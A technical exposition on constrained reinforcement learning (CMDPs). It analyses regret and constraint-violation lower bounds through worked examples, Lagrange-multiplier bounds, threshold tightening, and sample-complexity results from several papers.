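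The bound also does not hold for some classes of CMDP. The hard instance changes with K, since ε shrinks as K grows. If ε stayed at 0.0034 while K rose to 100 million, the learner would have about a million trials per combination and could easily find the right one. For any fixed MDP, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of K. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) studies this setting.

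Zhou and colleagues exclude instances with shrinking gaps by assuming that the CMDP is "well-separated". This means that if we remove actions until no optimal policy is left, every remaining policy falls short, in reward or on a constraint, by at least some amount that does not depend on K. The hidden-combination instance is not well-separated, because removing the better action causes a loss of only 12ε, or about 0.04, and that loss tends to zero as K grows. The instance therefore does not contradict their regret bound, which is of order H√K, up to logarithmic factors, with no S or A in it. In the running example H√K is 20,000. But the bound holds only when K exceeds a threshold that depends on S and A.

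### Why violation alone need not grow

The lower bound on regret does not carry over to violation simply by replacing reward with cost. Any shortfall from the best policy adds to regret, but a policy adds to violation only if its cost exceeds the threshold. When ζ is positive, a policy's cost can therefore be up to ζ above the minimum without causing any violation.

If the learner already has a safe policy, it can play that policy in every episode and never violate the constraint. If it has none but knows ζ, it can look for one while ignoring reward. Suppose it runs an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries only to minimise cost and has the regret rate above. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after n episodes its total cost exceeds that of the cheapest policy by at most √(H³SAn). Take

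n = H³SA/ζ²,

which is 80,000 episodes when ζ = 2. The total excess is then at most H³SA/ζ = 160,000, or 2 per episode. The average of the policies played so far therefore costs at most (b − ζ) + ζ = b, so it is safe, and the learner can play it for the rest of the run. The positive violation stops at 160,000 or less, whether the run lasts a million episodes or a billion. This holds with high probability. To control expected violation too, the learner would need a failure probability of about 1/K, which adds a factor logarithmic in K.

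Such a learner, like the one that always plays the careful policy, may do very badly on reward. That does not matter here, because a lower bound on violation alone would have to hold for this learner too.

The argument needs a positive ζ that stays fixed as K grows. In the hidden-combination MDP, ζ is 0 if each of the last 12 steps spent in the bad state has a cost of 1 and the threshold b is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, about 5.96. Only the better combination then meets the threshold, and each unit of regret in the original problem becomes a unit of signed violation. Every learner therefore has an expected violation of at least 20,400 on one of the 96 instances, and this bound grows like √K even if the learner ignores reward. The two results are consistent, because the cap of H³SA/ζ rises to √(H³SAK) if ζ shrinks to √(H³SA/K).

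With fixed slack, a learner can keep violation bounded with regret of order √K. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* proves that, with high probability, a learner can achieve zero violation if it knows a strictly safe policy, and violation that does not grow with K if such a policy exists but is unknown to it. A lower bound showing that violation must grow therefore needs a further condition. In the step-wise setting, Xiong and colleagues prove such a bound only for algorithms that always achieve sublinear regret.

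## A four-state example that sets regret against violation

One way to get a lower bound involving violation is to bound it together with regret. Zhou and colleagues use a CMDP in which the learner makes one decision per episode and does not know one number. They conclude that for every learning algorithm there is a well-separated CMDP, satisfying Slater's condition, on which either regret or violation is at least of order H√K. Their proof restricts what the learner may do, and whether this matters depends on how one totals regret and violation.

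### One decision and one unknown number

The states are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and every episode starts in state 0. Action u leads to state 1. Action v leads to state 2 with probability p and to state 3 otherwise. The first step gives no reward or utility, and from the second step on the process stays in the same state whatever the learner does. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and no utility. States 2 and 3 give no reward, but state 2 gives a utility of 1 per step and state 3 gives 0.5. The learner must collect an expected utility of at least (H − 1)/3 per episode.

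With H = 20 there are 19 paying steps, and the required utility is 6.33. An episode with u earns a reward of 19 and no utility. An episode with v earns no reward and an average utility of 19(1 + p)/2, which is 14.25 when p = 0.5. The only thing to choose is πᵥ, the probability of taking v at the first step:

maximise (H − 1)(1 − πᵥ), subject to πᵥ(H − 1)(1 + p)/2 ≥ (H − 1)/3.

Reward falls as πᵥ rises, so the best choice is the smallest value that meets the constraint,

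πᵥ⋆ = 2/(3(1 + p)).

The unknown p is either 0.5 or 0.5 + 1/√K, which is 0.501 when K is a million episodes. When p is higher, v yields more utility, so the learner can take u slightly more often and still meet the constraint. The table gives the harm from playing the mixture that is optimal for one value of p in every episode.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal probability of v | 0.444444 | 0.444148 |
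| Playing 0.444444 throughout | optimal | regret of 5,626 |
| Playing 0.444148 throughout | violation of 4,219 | optimal |

In every other respect the problem is easy. A policy that always takes v exceeds the required utility by 7.9, so the Slater margin is large. The CMDP is also well-separated. Without action u the learner would lose 10.6 in reward per episode, and without v it would fall 6.3 short on utility. The smaller of these gaps is (H − 1)/3 and does not shrink as K grows. (A formula in the appendix has ½ where this ⅓ belongs, but the final value there is correct.)

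### From confusion to a bound

Zhou and colleagues assume that the learner's πᵥ lies between the two optimal values in every episode. Their reason is that both optimal policies lie in this interval. They then set a threshold of 0.444296, near the middle of the interval, and ask whether the learner's πᵥ is at or above it in at least half the episodes.

If it is, and p = 0.501, its regret is at least 1,406. If it is not, and p = 0.5, its violation is at least 1,055. Both numbers exceed (H − 1)√K/20 = 950. Writing Φ for the event that the learner is at or above the threshold at least half the time,

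violation at p = 0.5, plus regret at p = 0.501, ≥ 950 · [P₀.₅₀₁(Φ) + P₀.₅(not Φ)].

These are the two biases from the coin example, with a divergence of about 2 nats, so the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality gives a bound of about

(e⁻²/40)(H − 1)√K,

or 64 in the running example. The printed constant, e²/40, would give 3,510, but two probabilities add up to at most 2, so the right side can't exceed 1,900.

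The bound of 64 can be raised to 195, even under the interval assumption. An episode gives information about p only if the learner takes v, which happens in at most 4/9 of episodes on average, so the divergence is about 0.89 nats.

The factor H appears because one decision determines the next 19 steps. S and A do not appear, because the learner is missing only one number, no matter how many states and actions are added. H√K is smaller than the unconstrained √(H³SAK), so the four-state example gives a weaker lower bound than the hidden combination. But it adds a √K rate on a problem whose gaps are fixed, and a link between regret and violation.

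### A learner that the proof leaves out

The interval assumption rules out cancellation in the two totals that the proof uses, because inside the interval no episode can have negative regret when p = 0.501 or negative violation when p = 0.5. But Zhou and colleagues state their theorem for signed totals, in which negative values can cancel positive ones.

A learner could take v in every episode until the utility it has observed reaches the total required for the whole run, K(H − 1)/3, and then take u in every remaining episode. Its πᵥ is 1 at first and 0 afterwards, both outside the interval. The calculation that follows does not come from the paper.

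Let N be the number of episodes in which the learner takes v. Each of them gives a utility of H − 1 with probability p and half as much otherwise, so the mean is m = (H − 1)(1 + p)/2. Even if v led to state 3 every time, the learner would reach its target after two thirds of the run, so it always gets there. Wald's identity says that if a rule for stopping uses only what it has seen so far, the expected total of independent and identically distributed terms equals the expected number of terms times their mean:

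E[total utility] = m·E[N].

The learner stops only when the total has reached K(H − 1)/3, so expected utility over the run is at least what the constraint requires, and expected signed violation is at most zero.

The total can pass the target by less than the utility of one episode, which is at most H − 1. Hence

m·E[N] < K(H − 1)/3 + (H − 1).

The optimal policy takes v in K(H − 1)/(3m) episodes on average, and each additional episode with v loses H − 1 in reward. So

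Regret(K) < (H − 1)·(H − 1)/m = 2(H − 1)/(1 + p).

This is 25.3 when p = 0.5, regardless of the length of the run. For a million episodes, the exact regret is about 8.4 and the exact signed violation is about −6.3. The rule works in both worlds without estimating p. On average, it takes v about 444,445 times when p = 0.5 and about 444,148 times when p = 0.501, because utility arrives a little faster in the second case.

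Regret and violation together are thus below even the corrected bound of 64, and the difference grows with K, so the proof fails under its own definitions. The theorem could still be true, because another well-separated CMDP might force every learner to reach the bound.

Under this rule, regret and violation both average almost zero, but they vary widely between runs. The number of episodes with v has a standard deviation of about 222. If v happens to lead to state 2 unusually often, the learner switches early. It has then received enough utility, but violation depends on the expected utility of the policies it played, which is too low. In a single run, violation has a standard deviation of about 3,170 and regret has one of about 4,220, and the two move in opposite directions.

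### When the bound does hold

That variation is unavoidable. Let M be the sum of the learner's πᵥ over all episodes. In a given run, signed regret is (H − 1)(M − Kπᵥ⋆) and signed violation is m(Kπᵥ⋆ − M). Regret is therefore at least about 2,810 if p = 0.501 and M is at least 444,296, while violation is at least about 2,110 if p = 0.5 and M is below 444,296.

Even a learner that takes v in every episode gathers only about 2 nats of evidence, so the probabilities of these two errors add up to at least 0.068. Regret or violation therefore exceeds 2,100 with probability at least 0.034 in one of the two worlds. This argument does not limit πᵥ. A learner can keep both signed totals small in expectation, but it cannot guarantee, with a failure probability below 3.4 percent, that both grow more slowly than √K.

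The original proof works for every learner with positive regret and positive violation. If πᵥ is outside the interval in some episode, moving it to the nearer end doesn't increase either positive total in either world. Leaving the interval can therefore help a learner only by giving it information, and the 2-nat figure already allows for the most it could gather.

Treating each episode separately also improves the constant. In every episode the learner is on one side of 0.444296, which adds at least 0.0028 to the regret in one world or at least 0.0021 to the violation in the other. After k episodes the divergence is at most about 2k/K, so the two error probabilities for the next episode sum to at least ½exp(−2k/K). Summing over the run gives a bound of about 456 instead of 64.

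The stopping rule does very badly by this measure. Its positive regret is about 4.7 million, and its positive violation is about 3.5 million because every episode with u falls 6.33 short.

It is enough to forbid cancellation in one of the two totals. In this example

positive regret = signed regret + (2/(1 + p)) × positive violation,

so a learner with little signed regret and little positive violation would have little positive regret too, which the bound rules out. The same reasoning works with the roles of regret and violation exchanged. To escape the √K rate, a learner must be able to offset both its violations and its losses of reward. That makes the result relevant to most safety applications, where the user cares about positive violation, whatever one thinks about regret. It also agrees with the rate of H√K, up to logarithmic factors, that Zhou and colleagues give for a modified version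 of their own algorithm when violations cannot cancel.

### Why a gap between policies does not help

In an unconstrained problem, a fixed gap between the best policy and the rest usually reduces regret from √K to log K. Some deterministic policy is optimal, and there are finitely many deterministic policies. Once the learner has enough data to tell which is best, it plays exactly that policy and incurs no further regret.

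Some logarithmic loss remains, because the learner has to keep its chance of a lasting mistake very small. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives a lower bound of this kind by comparing two MDPs in which one action at step t leads to a good state with probability ½ − Δ/(H − t) or ½ + Δ/(H − t), where Δ is the smallest gap. In at least one of them, the learner must choose the wrong action at least (H − t)²·log K/(256Δ²) times on average. With H = 20, t = 4, Δ = 1 and a million episodes, that is about 14 wrong choices, each of which reduces the reward by 1 unit.

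A constraint does not by itself rule out logarithmic rates. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (2022) covers a learner that chooses among a finite set of options with unknown reward and unknown risk. The number of times it picks an option that is too risky, or that has a lower reward than the best safe one, grows only logarithmically. If the four-state learner had to choose between always taking u and always taking v, its problem would be of this type. It would also be very easy, because only v is safe and u can be recognized as unsafe from its lack of utility. But always taking v yields no reward, while the best mixture yields 10.6 per episode.

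Once mixtures are allowed, the gap of 6.3 measures only how easily the learner discovers that it needs both actions. It still has to find the right proportion, which can take any value in a continuous range. After k episodes it knows p to within roughly 1/√k, so its πᵥ is off by a similar amount. Reward and utility are both linear in πᵥ, so the loss in each episode is proportional to this error. The sum of 1/√k over K episodes is about 2√K, so the total loss grows as √K.

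The best policy here is at the edge of what the constraint permits, so a πᵥ slightly too high loses reward in proportion to the error, and one slightly too low violates the constraint in proportion to the error. If the loss were instead proportional to the square of the error, as it is near the top of a smooth curve, the total would be a sum of terms proportional to 1/k, which grows like log K.

### The bandit problem behind the example

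The idea comes from *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022). In each of T rounds of a safe linear bandit, the learner picks a point x from a known region and observes a noisy reward and a noisy risk, both linear in x. There are no states. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the learner picks x between 0 and 1 and earns x, and the choice is safe if ax ≤ ¼. The unknown a is either (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2.

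The largest safe x is 1/(4a). With a million rounds and κ = 1/√T = 0.001, it is 0.5005 or 0.4995. The other candidates for an optimum are the ends of the region, and both are clearly wrong. Choosing x = 0 loses at least 0.4 in reward, and x = 1 exceeds the limit by at least ⅛. Even so, the learner cannot estimate a to a precision much better than 1/√T. Chen and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an instance, with all wrong corners at least ⅛ away in reward or safety, on which expected regret or expected violation is at least of order √T. A learner on the wrong side of the midpoint loses about κ/2 in reward or exceeds the limit by about κ/4 in each round. (Their sketch of the argument has 2κ for both, which affects the constant but not the rate.)

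Both totals in this theorem are sums of positive parts, so the theorem needs no restriction on how the learner mixes. The gap in the CMDP proof therefore appears to have arisen when the example was reused with signed totals.

Their work also shows that the √T can be split unevenly between regret and violation. Their algorithm, DOSLB, is optimistic about both reward and safety. In each round it considers every action that might be safe given the data, and picks the one with the highest plausible reward. Early on it may be wrong about which constraints hold with equality at the optimum, but the number of such mistakes is only about log²T divided by the square of a gap. After that, its errors almost always favour reward over safety.

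Under a condition that rules out certain degenerate optima, the algorithm's positive regret is of order log²T and its positive violation is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If we count only the part of each violation above a fixed tolerance, the total also grows no faster than log²T. In the four-state example, the corresponding learner would keep its πᵥ at the lowest value that might still satisfy the constraint, so its errors would cause violation but almost no regret. A user who can tolerate shortfalls of 0.01 per episode would not count most of this violation, because the shortfalls soon become smaller than that.

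### Logarithmic guarantees that track a budget

Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, claim that both the loss of reward and the constraint violation can grow as slowly as log N, where N is the number of rounds of sampling, with a constant that depends on the problem. This seems to contradict the result that Zhou and colleagues published the same year. Jiang and Ye work mainly with discounted processes that never end and extend the method to episodes of fixed length.

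They measure the gap between corners of the linear program's feasible region, not between policies in general, because a suboptimal mixture can be arbitrarily close to the best one. Their algorithm first finds which state-action pairs the optimal solution uses. It removes one pair at a time, solves the estimated linear program again, and leaves the pair out if the value hardly changes. It uses a similar test to find the constraints that determine the solution. With enough data to resolve the gaps, the algorithm keeps the right set with high probability, then solves a system of linear equations for the remaining unknowns.

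Solving these equations with the estimated coefficients and the original threshold would leave an error of about 1/√n in round n, and these errors would add up to order √N. Jiang and Ye instead replace the threshold with the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining rounds. After each round they subtract the observed cost from the budget, weighted by how much the current solution uses each action. They do the same for the flow equations, which the estimated transitions satisfy only approximately. If early rounds use too little of the budget, later rounds can use more, and vice versa.

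In the four-state example, the corresponding learner would set πᵥ in each episode to

(utility still required ÷ episodes left) ÷ (average utility per episode with v so far).

The first ratio starts at 6.33 and drifts randomly but slowly. It typically differs from that value by about 0.08 with 10,000 episodes left, and by about 0.8 with 100 left. Since v can supply 14.25 per episode, the learner can correct such errors until very near the end. In their general analysis, Jiang and Ye bound the expected number of rounds that remain when the ratio first leaves a fixed range around its starting value. The bound is of order log N, which is where the logarithm comes from.

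The stopping rule tracks the same budget more crudely. It plays extreme policies, whereas re-solving keeps almost every πᵥ close to the optimum. By a rough calculation, the re-solving learner's positive violation is several thousand over a million episodes, compared with 3.5 million for the stopping rule. That several thousand is still of order H√K, as the lower bound requires, and only the signed totals are small.

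Jiang and Ye's statement of their guarantee fits this explanation. They bound total expected reward and total expected cost over all rounds, so errors can cancel between rounds and between runs. They then average the solutions from all rounds into a single policy, and claim that about 1/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors, bring its reward and its cost within ε of what they should be. The policy from a single run could not achieve this in the four-state example, because the optimal mixtures for p = 0.5 and for a p larger by a small multiple of ε differ by order ε, and telling these two values of p apart takes about 1/ε² samples.

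But they define the value of the returned policy as an average over the random data too. Under the stopping rule, for example, the average policy takes v with probability N/K, where N is now the number of episodes with v. The expected value of N/K is within a millionth of the optimum, but in a typical run N/K is off by about 0.0002.

Some details of the theorem are hard to interpret. The printed bound on the total loss is proportional to log(N)/N, while the abstract and the proof sketch have log N. The constraint inequality limits unspent budget rather than overspending, although the later claim about the returned policy does cover overspending. The discounted version also assumes that every state has an action that consumes nothing. When utility is converted to cost, state 3 of the four-state example always costs 0.5 per step, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the example.

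The constants are also large. For fixed-length episodes with one constraint, the number of samples is proportional to (SH + 1)³SA divided by several problem-dependent quantities that may be small. In the running example, (SH + 1)³SA is about 325 million.

The most important difference from the learning problem in Zhou and colleagues' paper is whether losses during exploration count. The main result of Jiang and Ye relies on a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample for any state and action. Their extension to online learning collects data with a separate, fixed policy that visits every state and action often enough, and uses those data to compute solutions. The bound excludes the reward lost and the cost incurred by that policy, whereas an online learner in a CMDP is evaluated on every episode it plays.

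In the four-state example this makes little difference, because the learner needs v anyway and learns about p whenever it takes p. In a larger CMDP, the learner would also have to try actions that the optimal policy never uses. With fixed gaps it might need to try them only a logarithmic number of times, as in unconstrained problems, but the online result of Jiang and Ye bounds the number of samples, not the regret or violation incurred while collecting them.

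## How much reward one unit of violation buys

In the careful-and-bold example, each unit of cost above the threshold brings 1.5 units of reward. In the four-state example, each unit of missing utility brings 2/(1 + p), or 1.33 when p = 0.5. Every CMDP with some slack has such a rate, called the optimal Lagrange multiplier, and it is at most H/ζ. This bound limits both the reward a learner can gain per unit of violation and the reward it must give up per unit to stop violating the constraint.

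### The multiplier as a price

Let R⋆(x) be the largest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most x, so that R⋆(b) = R(π⋆). This curve never falls as x rises, because a looser threshold permits more policies. It is also concave, because mixing the best policies for two thresholds gives a policy for any threshold in between, with a reward on the straight line joining their rewards.

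The optimal multiplier λ⋆ is the slope of this curve at b. More precisely, it is a number λ⋆ ≥ 0 such that

R(π) − λ⋆(C(π) − b) ≤ R(π⋆) for every policy π.

If we subtract λ⋆ from a policy's reward for each unit of cost above b, and add λ⋆ for each unit below b, no policy does better than π⋆. When the cost of π⋆ is below b, the constraint does not bind and λ⋆ is zero.

The strong duality theorem for CMDPs guarantees that such a number exists. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) points out that the problem is not concave in the policy, so the standard theorem of convex optimisation does not apply directly. Strong duality still holds because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure.

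To bound λ⋆, mix the optimal policy with the safest one. Let π_c be a policy with the lowest possible cost, b − ζ. Before each episode, choose π_c with probability Δ/ζ and π⋆ otherwise, where 0 < Δ ≤ ζ. The expected cost is at most

(1 − Δ/ζ)·b + (Δ/ζ)·(b − ζ) = b − Δ.

The mixture therefore meets a threshold that is stricter by Δ, and it gives up only (Δ/ζ)·(R(π⋆) − R(π_c)) in reward. On the other hand, the inequality that defines λ⋆ requires any policy with cost at most b − Δ to earn at least λ⋆Δ less than π⋆. Together,

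λ⋆Δ ≤ R⋆(b) − R⋆(b − Δ) ≤ (Δ/ζ)·(R(π⋆) − R(π_c)) ≤ HΔ/ζ.

Dividing by Δ gives λ⋆ ≤ H/ζ. The middle term of the chain gives a sharper bound, (R(π⋆) − R(π_c))/ζ. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) proves the sharper form for any strictly safe policy, with that policy's slack in the denominator. A baseline policy with slack d therefore gives λ⋆ ≤ H/d, even if the learner does not know ζ.

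With several constraints, the same argument bounds the sum of the multipliers if a single policy has slack ζ in every constraint. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (2024) states strong duality with the multipliers restricted to those whose sum is at most H/ζ.

### A worked example

In an example with H = 20 and a cost threshold of 10, a safy policy has cost 8 and reward 0, a risky policy has cost 12 and reward 20, and the learner can mix them. The best mixture that meets the threshold puts equal weight on each policy and has cost 10 and reward 10. The Slater margin is 2, because the safe policy's cost is 2 below the threshold.

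If the threshold drops to 9.9, the share of risky episodes falls from 0.5 to (9.9 − 8)/4 = 0.475 and the reward falls to 9.5. If it rises to 10.1, the reward rises to 10.5. Changing the threshold by 0.1 changes the reward by 0.5, so λ⋆ = 5.

The general bound on the multiplier is H/ζ = 10, twice the true value, because it uses 20 as the most π⋆ could earn over the safe policy, while π⋆ actually earns only 10 more. The sharper bound uses the actual difference and gives (10 − 0)/2 = 5, which is exact. In the careful-and-bold example, H/ζ is also 10, but the multiplier is only 1.5.

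The general bound can be nearly exact too. If the risky policy's cost were 10.1 instead of 12, the best mixture would use that policy about 95 percent of the time, and the multiplier would be 20/2.1 ≈ 9.5. With the original two policies and a threshold of 12, the learner can play the risky policy all the time. Relaxing the threshold then gains nothing, while tightening it loses 5 in reward per unit. The curve of best reward against threshold therefore has a corner at 12, where every number from 0 to 5 is an optimal multiplier, and the largest of them equals H/ζ = 20/4.

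### What tightening costs

The right-hand part of the chain above is the tightening lemma. Planning with threshold b − Δ instead of b lowers the reward per episode by at most HΔ/ζ. Liu and colleagues prove the lemma with this mixture. In the worked example, the bound is 1 for Δ = 0.1, and the actual loss is 0.5.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses the same mixture for discounted processes, where it also shows that the tightened problem still has a solution. The loss can also be bounded using the multiplier, as *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) does when it studies how the best average reward changes with the cost budget. The loss is at most Δ times the multiplier of the tightened problem, which has a margin of ζ − Δ, so the bound is HΔ/(ζ − Δ). For small Δ the two bounds are almost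 equal. At Δ = 1 in the worked example, mixing gives a bound of 10 and the multiplier gives 20, while the true loss is 5.

The tightening can also change during the run. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Δ shrinks roughly as 1/√k in episode k, so with fixed slack the total reward lost to tightening is of order √K.

### What breaking the constraint can earn

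Adding up the inequality that defines λ⋆ over all episodes gives a floor under regret:

Regret(K) ≥ −λ⋆ · Violation(K),

where both totals are signed. If the violation is some positive V, regret is at least −HV/ζ. A learner that always plays the risky policy has a violation of 2 million after a million episodes and a regret of minus 10 million, exactly five times as much. It has reached the floor, and so has every other mixture of these two policies.

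When the signed violation is negative, the same formula gives the regret per unit of unused budget. The learner that always plays the careful policy leaves 2 million units of its cost budget unused, and its regret is 1.5 times that, or 3 million. Here we cannot replace λ⋆ by H/ζ, because that would imply a regret of at least 20 million, well above the actual 3 million.

A version for single policies uses only positive violation. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves, in terms of losses instead of rewards, that no policy can beat π⋆ by more than λ⋆ times its positive violation. It follows that

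positive regret ≤ signed regret + λ⋆ × positive violation.

This extends the careful-and-bold example to every CMDP with fixed rewards and positive slack. An algorithm with small signed regret and small positive violation also has small positive regret, although the bound may be larger by a factor of H/ζ.

The floor also shows how heavily an algorithm must penalise violation. Suppose it maximises reward minus U times positive violation. In the worked example, always playing the risky policy scores 20 − 2U, while the best feasible mixture scores 10. U = 4 is too weak a penalty, because the risky policy still scores 12. Any U above 5 makes the feasible mixture best. An algorithm that does not know λ⋆ can set U = H/ζ, which *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* shows is large enough to offset the reward of any infeasible policy.

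A penalty U strictly above λ⋆ also limits the violation. If a policy's shortfall in reward plus U times its positive violation is at most B, the floor implies that its violation is at most B/(U − λ⋆). With U = 10, λ⋆ = 5 and B = 1, the violation is at most 0.2. Liu and colleagues use this inequality to turn a bound on the combined total into a bound on violation. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, prove a similar inequality for a smooth penalty with a capped slope. The cap must exceed the multiplier, and they assume that the learner knows the Slater margin.

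### Exchanging violation for regret

Suppose an algorithm guarantees regret of at most R and signed violation of at most V over K episodes. To remove the violation, run it with the threshold b − V/K. Its total cost is then at most

K·(b − V/K) + V = Kb,

so its signed violation is at most zero. Its regret against the best policy for the stricter threshold is still at most R. By the tightening lemma, that policy earns at most (H/ζ)·(V/K) less per episode than π⋆, so

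Regret(K) ≤ R + HV/ζ.

With V = 20,000 and a million episodes, the threshold has to fall by only 0.02. The bound on the extra regret is 200,000, and the actual increase in the worked example is 100,000. Tightening the constraint by Δ adds HΔK/ζ to Liu and colleagues' regret bound and subtracts ΔK from their violation bound.

The learner must know K and a numerical value for V, not just a rate such as Õ(√K). It must also know that ζ is larger than V/K, or the stricter threshold may be impossible to meet. The guarantees have to hold for the tightened problem, whose margin is only ζ − V/K. If they depend on the margin, the safest choice is to keep the tightening below ζ/2 and compute V for a margin of ζ/2, which requires a known lower bound on ζ. The learner does not need a safe policy or the value of λ⋆.

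If the learner does have a safe policy with margin d, a simpler method is to leave the threshold alone and reserve V/d episodes for the safe policy. Those episodes save V in cost and lose at most HV/d in reward. In the worked example, 10,000 safe episodes each lose 10, for the same total loss of 100,000. Neither method removes positive violation, as the oscillating dual learner showed for tightening.

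The exchange implies that if every learner with zero violation has regret at least L, then R + HV/ζ is at least L for every learner, apart from the small change in margin. This is the basis of a joint lower bound on regret and violation.

Relaxing the threshold to lower regret is less reliable than tightening it to lower violation. Tightening by Δ lowers the guaranteed violation by Δ per episode on every instance where the stricter threshold can be met. Relaxing by Δ gains at most λ⋆Δ reward per episode and may gain nothing. In the hidden-combination CMDP, every policy has the same cost, so λ⋆ is zero and no amount of permitted violation reduces the unavoidable regret.

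### When the slack vanishes

When ζ is fixed, the exchange multiplies V by a constant, so an algorithm with regret and violation of order √K can be converted into one with regret of order √K and no signed violation. If ζ shrinks like K^(−1/4), the regret bound grows to order K^(3/4). If ζ shrinks like 1/√K, the bound is of order K, which is no guarantee. The bound reaches HK, the largest possible regret, exactly when ζ = V/K, where the tightened threshold permits only policies with the lowest possible cost.

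A small margin makes the multiplier large only if reward rises steeply near the threshold. If the safe policy's cost changes to 9.9995, so that ζ = 0.0005, and the risky policy's cost stays at 12, the multiplier is still about 10, far below H/ζ = 40,000. The best feasible mixture earns only 0.005 per episode, so always playing the safe policy loses just 5,000 in reward over the whole run.

The following calculation, which does not come from the papers above, shows that linear regret can then be unavoidable. The safe policy has a known cost of 9.9995 and earns 0. The risky policy earns 20, and its cost is 9.5 plus 1 more if a coin lands heads. The probability of heads is either 0.5005 or 0.4995, so the risky policy's expected cost is either 10.0005 or 9.9995. The Slater margin is 0.0005, or 1/(2√K), in both cases. The best choice is to play each policy half the time if the risky policy's expected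 cost is 10.0005, and to always play the risky policy if it is 9.9995, since it then satisfies the constraint.

Suppose a learner's signed violation is at most zero with probability at least 0.99 in each world. In the costlier world, it then plays the risky policy more than half the time with probability at most 0.01. As with the two coins earlier, a million tosses give about 2 nats of evidence, so the probability of this error and the probability of playing the risky policy at most half the time in the cheaper world add up to at least 0.068. The second error therefore has probability at least 0.057. It loses the learner at least 10 million in reward, so the expected regret in the cheaper world is at least 570,000. If ζ is set to 1/(2√K) as K grows, the evidence stays at 2 nats and this loss grows in proportion to K.

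A learner that may exceed the budget by 500 over the whole run avoids this difficulty. It can play the risky policy in every episode, and its regret is then never positive. In the costlier world, those 500 units of violation bring 10 million in reward, or 20,000 per unit.

Small margins also delay guarantees that rely on tightening the threshold. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* needs an initial period of order H⁴S³A/ζ², up to logarithms, before the tightened threshold is sure to be feasible. When ζ is of order 1/√K, that period is longer than the run. Even with ζ = 2, the running example would need more than a million episodes. With a failure probability of 0.05, the paper's formula still tightens the threshold by about 700 in the millionth episode, although no policy's cost can exceed 20.

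Allowing a small violation removes the multiplier bound's dependence on ζ. If the learner plans with b + τ instead of b, the relaxed problem has a margin of at least τ, so its multiplier is at most H/τ. With H = 20 and τ = 0.1, this limit is 200. Liu and colleagues use this relaxation when they allow the final policy a small violation, and their resulting bound does not depend on ζ.

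## Lower bounds for returning a feasible policy, and what they imply for regret

If every learner with zero violation has regret of at least L, the exchange rate H/ζ turns L into a joint bound on regret and violation. The unconstrained bound √(H³SAK) is one possible value for L, but it does not depend on ζ, because the constraint never binds in the instances that prove it. A larger value comes from a slightly different problem, in which the learner collects data and then returns a single policy, and only the quality of that policy counts.

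### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Sample complexity is the amount of data an algorithm needs to return a good enough policy with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected reward is at most ε below R(π⋆). The returned policy may exceed the cost threshold by up to ε under relaxed feasibility, but not at all under strict feasibility.

Much of this research assumes a generative model, the kind of simulator that Jiang and Ye use. It returns a next state for a chosen state and action, and each returned state counts as one sample. An online learner has a harder task because it can only try an action in a state it has reached. A lower bound for algorithms with a generative model also applies to online learners, because the simulator can reproduce their episodes step by step.

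Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, solve the problem for discounted CMDPs. In these the process never ends, and a reward received t steps after the start counts only γᵗ times its face value, for some γ slightly below 1. The total is at most 1/(1−γ), which plays the role of H. Up to logarithmic factors, the numbers of samples that suffice are

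relaxed feasibility: SA/((1−γ)³ε²)

strict feasibility: SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With γ = 0.95, the maximum total is 20, as in the running example. For ε = 1 and ζ = 2 the two formulas give 320,000 and 32 million samples, ignoring constants. The ratio between them is 1/((1−γ)ζ)², here 100, which is the square of the bound on the Lagrange multiplier. If ζ were as large as possible, 1/(1−γ), the two formulas would coincide. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study the corresponding problem for average reward.

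The relaxed bound equals the number of samples needed in an ordinary MDP, and it cannot be lower because an ordinary MDP is a constrained MDP whose constraint never binds. The unconstrained lower bound originally covered algorithms that estimate the optimal value. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) extends it to algorithms that return a policy. Estimating the value of a given policy takes only about S/((1−γ)³ε²) samples, without the factor A. When there are many actions, evaluating the returned policy therefore adds relatively few samples, so an algorithm that needed too few samples to find a good policy could also be used to estimate the optimal value with fewer samples than the earlier bound allows.

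Vaswani and colleagues use the same algorithm for both settings, but with different constraint thresholds. It samples every state-action pair the same number of times, builds an estimated model, and solves it with a Lagrange multiplier. The constraint requires total utility to be at least b, so a higher threshold is stricter. The algorithm lowers the threshold by 3ε/8 for relaxed feasibility and raises it by ε(1−γ)ζ/20 for strict feasibility. (Their proof sketch has 40 in place of 20.) With the numbers above, it lowers the threshold by 0.375 in the relaxed case and raises it by 0.005 in the strict case.

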